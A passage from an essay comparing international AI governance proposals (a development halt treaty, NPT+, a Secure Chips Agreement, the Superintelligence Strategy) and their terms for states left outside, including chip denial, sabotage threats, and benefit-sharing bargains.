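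The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The Council could amend the agreement without the consent of the agreement's other members. Those members could recommend changes, but the Council would not have to adopt them. The agreement's technical body would pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments, including, for example, the unfiltered declarations of a Brazilian data centre.

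The terms for non-party states are much harsher:

- **Article I** lets only members own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them.
- **Article VI** tells members to presume against selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Selling them other advanced chips also requires authorisation.
- **Article X** encourages members to help detect dangerous AI work in outside countries, but does not oblige them to.
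- **Article XII** lets a member take "Protective Actions" against a state or group that is developing superintelligence or is about to. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes.
- **Article XV** lets a member leave on 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

Article VI would affect more than AI hardware, because the draft counts any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process as advanced, including the processors in modern phones and laptops. Non-members would therefore depend on the technical body to authorise sales of ordinary electronics. They could still rent monitored AI chips in member states over the internet, but Scher and colleagues note that members could cut off this access too, along with access to AI models.

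Article XII makes force a last resort. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They must publicly explain what they are attacking and when they will stop, and they may not annex territory or pursue regime change. But the threshold for action is lower than these conditions suggest, because unauthorised development beyond the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Article XII also applies those limits to non-parties, which never accepted them. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, so a country could face this presumption after training a mid-sized model for translation.

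A single member could decide to attack, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Since the Council acts by consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese strike unless the attacker agreed. Other members promise not to retaliate, but the state under attack has made no such promise. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence. Israel made the same argument when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the UN Security Council condemned that attack.

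The draft has no article on how a state joins. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every state, helped by offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctions on some holdouts. They suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for its nuclear plants. Members could usually buy chips from each other, but buying chipmaking equipment would need the Council's unanimous approval, because the buyer might build up an industry and then leave the agreement.

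Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. Emery‑Xu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they ever will, having found no clear case of great powers agreeing to verifiable limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Great powers gave up biological weapons when they already had nuclear ones. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences once such defences began to look workable. A halt would need American and Chinese leaders to believe that superintelligence would probably destroy its owner too, and so would have little value as a weapon.

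### The terms side by side

| | NPT+ | Secure Chips Agreement | Superintelligence Strategy | Halt on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may hold advanced AI** | A few great powers | States that meet the agency's standards | Competing states, short of a bid for dominance | Nobody may build superintelligence; members may run existing AI |
| **What outsiders lose** | The technology and probably large numbers of chips | Large quantities of the best AI chips | Chips and dangerous models, if they are "rogue actors" | AI chips, chipmaking equipment and perhaps other advanced chips |
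| **What they receive** | Economic help, possibly hosted models and security guarantees | Chips, once they qualify | No membership bargain | Rented computing power, which members could cut off |
| **How they can join** | The club stays small | Regulate AI and accept monitoring | There is nothing to join | Terms not set; the Council starts with the United States and China |
| **What happens if they build their own** | Pressure from the great powers | No more chips | Sabotage, if a rival sees a bid for dominance | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |

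### Whether denial only buys time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2025 that non-proliferation can only delay the spread of AI capabilities. The first developer to reach a new capability spends a great deal, but the cost then falls until many others can afford it. Toner would use the delay to adapt, for example by repairing vulnerable software, instead of trying to keep the capability scarce permanently.

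The interval may be short. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about four years and two months, which is within reach of those 1,000 H100s. A single discovery can shorten the interval further. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of progress.

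One reply is that a state that can't buy new chips may match today's best models in four years, but the leaders will have better ones by then. That lead matters if the aim is to stay ahead of a rival's army, but it doesn't help with a capability that is dangerous in itself, such as designing a pathogen, because a group that acquires it four years late can still cause an epidemic.

Scher and colleagues accept that costs will fall and conclude that governments must ban the research that lowers them. They warn that without a ban, consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They also doubt that defenders can always adapt in time. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the same doubt about power grids and water systems, whose operators can leave known software flaws unrepaired for years. But a research ban would be hard to enforce because inspectors could not reliably find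 the small clusters that much of this research needs, so it would probably slow the fall in costs without stopping it.

Denial still has some value under Toner's argument, because four years is long enough to repair a great deal of software, though perhaps not to replace an electricity grid. But a government that relies on denial alone will be no safer when the four years end.

### Whether excluded states would race or hide

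Excluding states from advanced AI could make some of them more reckless. Emery‑Xu and colleagues warn that a state with little computing power and serious security fears may skip safety precautions to keep up. Reducing its access without ending it could do more harm than good. Such a state would also have a reason to work in secret. In a study of research bans, Scher treats a covert state project with its own hidden data centres as one of the main threats to a halt.

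Supporters of a halt reply that leaving anyone out would be worse. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. They also expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project, though perhaps not a small one.

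Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. This drop could happen only where a government enforced the ban. A government outside the agreement could try to hire the researchers who had lost their jobs. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for preventing this: an international centre founded in 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work. Members of the agreement would have to make the researchers similar offers before an outsider made better ones.

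Threats of sabotage could also encourage states to conceal their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to make them more transparent to rivals, so that a misunderstanding would be less likely to lead to an attack. But both measures would also make the data centres easier targets, so a government that expected an attack might prefer to bury them or split them into smaller sites.

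The leading state may be harder to persuade than the states behind it. Daley points out that a state that expects to fall behind may welcome monitoring because it warns of a rival's progress, while one that expects a lasting lead has no reason to take part. A club of holders avoids this difficulty by letting the leaders keep what they have, which makes the club easier to form but leaves excluded states with more to fear.

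### When sharing could persuade a laggard to stop

A state that gives up advanced AI takes much of the loss immediately but receives the promised benefits over many years. In 2022 Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager modelled when sharing technology can persuade a laggard to leave a race. Emery‑Xu, Trager and colleagues cite the model for the finding that formal guarantees to share benefits can induce some weaker states to drop out. With fewer competitors, the remaining states have less reason to cut corners on safety.

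A much simpler calculation, separate from their model, shows what such a bargain requires. The laggard does better by dropping out if:

*qB* ≥ *pV* − *c*

*B* is the value of the benefits offered, and *q* is the chance that the leader keeps its promise. *V* is the value of winning the race, *p* is the laggard's chance of winning, and *c* is its cost of racing.

Suppose winning is worth 100, racing takes resources worth 4, and the laggard has a 10% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 6 on average. If the leader offers benefits worth 10 for not racing, the laggard should accept if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the leader will keep its word. With a 20% chance of winning, racing is worth 16, and even a guaranteed benefit of 10 is not enough. The bargain is therefore most likely to work with states that are far behind.

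The leader also has to be careful about what it shares. If the shared technology itself raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 20%, the laggard can take it and go on racing. Hosted access to a finished model helps a racer less than chips or weights do, so it is safer to offer. But it is also the easiest benefit to withdraw, which lowers *q*. After the American order of June 2026 cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, few governments would assume such access was permanent.

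The calculation leaves out security. If a rival's victory would threaten the lagging state's survival, economic benefits alone may not persuade it to stop, so Emery‑Xu and colleagues add security guarantees. They also ask whether states can enjoy the benefits of AI without receiving the dangerous technology or its inputs. They expect a ban on chip exports to be difficult or impossible to set up if ordinary economies depend on the same chips as advanced AI.

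Holders could make their promises more credible by giving up some control. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only if several parties approved it. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently shut down the other's clusters. Engineers might adapt these ideas to protect recipients from a single angry supplier, for instance by requiring several states to agree before anyone could cut off a member's computing power. The supplier would then be slower to stop real misuse, and it might refuse the arrangement for that reason.

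### How a middle power might decide

Suppose a democracy of 40 million people has chips equivalent to 5,000 H100s. Its companies train fairly capable models, and its army uses one for planning. A hostile neighbour has a larger army and an AI industry of similar size.

A country that needs to buy chips and has a rival neighbour would probably join the Secure Chips Agreement. It would have to regulate its companies and let auditors into its data centres, but it could then buy the chips it needs. If the neighbour refused to comply, it would lose access to new chips, which gives the country another reason to join. If both complied, their rivalry would continue with somewhat safer models. The main risk is that the supplier states might later change the standards for political reasons. The country could resist this better if it made something the others needed. Belfield notes that American allies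 could threaten to combine their chip industries, researchers and energy in their own project if the United States shut them out.

A country's decision on NPT+ would depend on its neighbour. If both stayed outside the club of states allowed to have advanced AI, each would gain from the other's restraint, as Argentina and Brazil did when they gave up their nuclear programmes. But the neighbour might have a patron in the club that quietly supplied it with better models. The country would be unwise to give up its own AI industry without a security guarantee from another great power, and even then it would have to trust that power for decades.

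The Superintelligence Strategy would not give a democracy with ordinary diplomatic relations any agreement to sign. Such a country would probably not count as a pariah state, so it could keep buying chips and building models. However, a neighbour could call its next large data centre a bid for dominance and use the strategy as an excuse to attack. The country would be wise to publish what it was building and strengthen its cyber defences. It would also need an ally willing to reject the neighbour's excuse.

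The halt would put the most pressure on a state with 5,000 H100s. Such a state could pass the training limit in less than two and a half days, so staying outside would expose it to sanctions and possibly sabotage, and it would lose its supply of AI chips. If it joined, its companies would have to stop training their largest models, and Washington and Beijing would receive information about its data centres. If China were allied with the state's neighbour, this could be a serious military risk, and a Chinese inspector could also block its medium-sized training runs. The state would probably join anyway, particularly if its neighbour did, but more out of fear than by free consent.

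None of the four designs would protect the country from cheaper weapons. Its neighbour could still put a small computer and targeting software in a drone like the Molniya, which would take far too little computing power to be monitored even under the halt. The country would therefore have good reason to keep its own military AI programme whichever agreement it joined.
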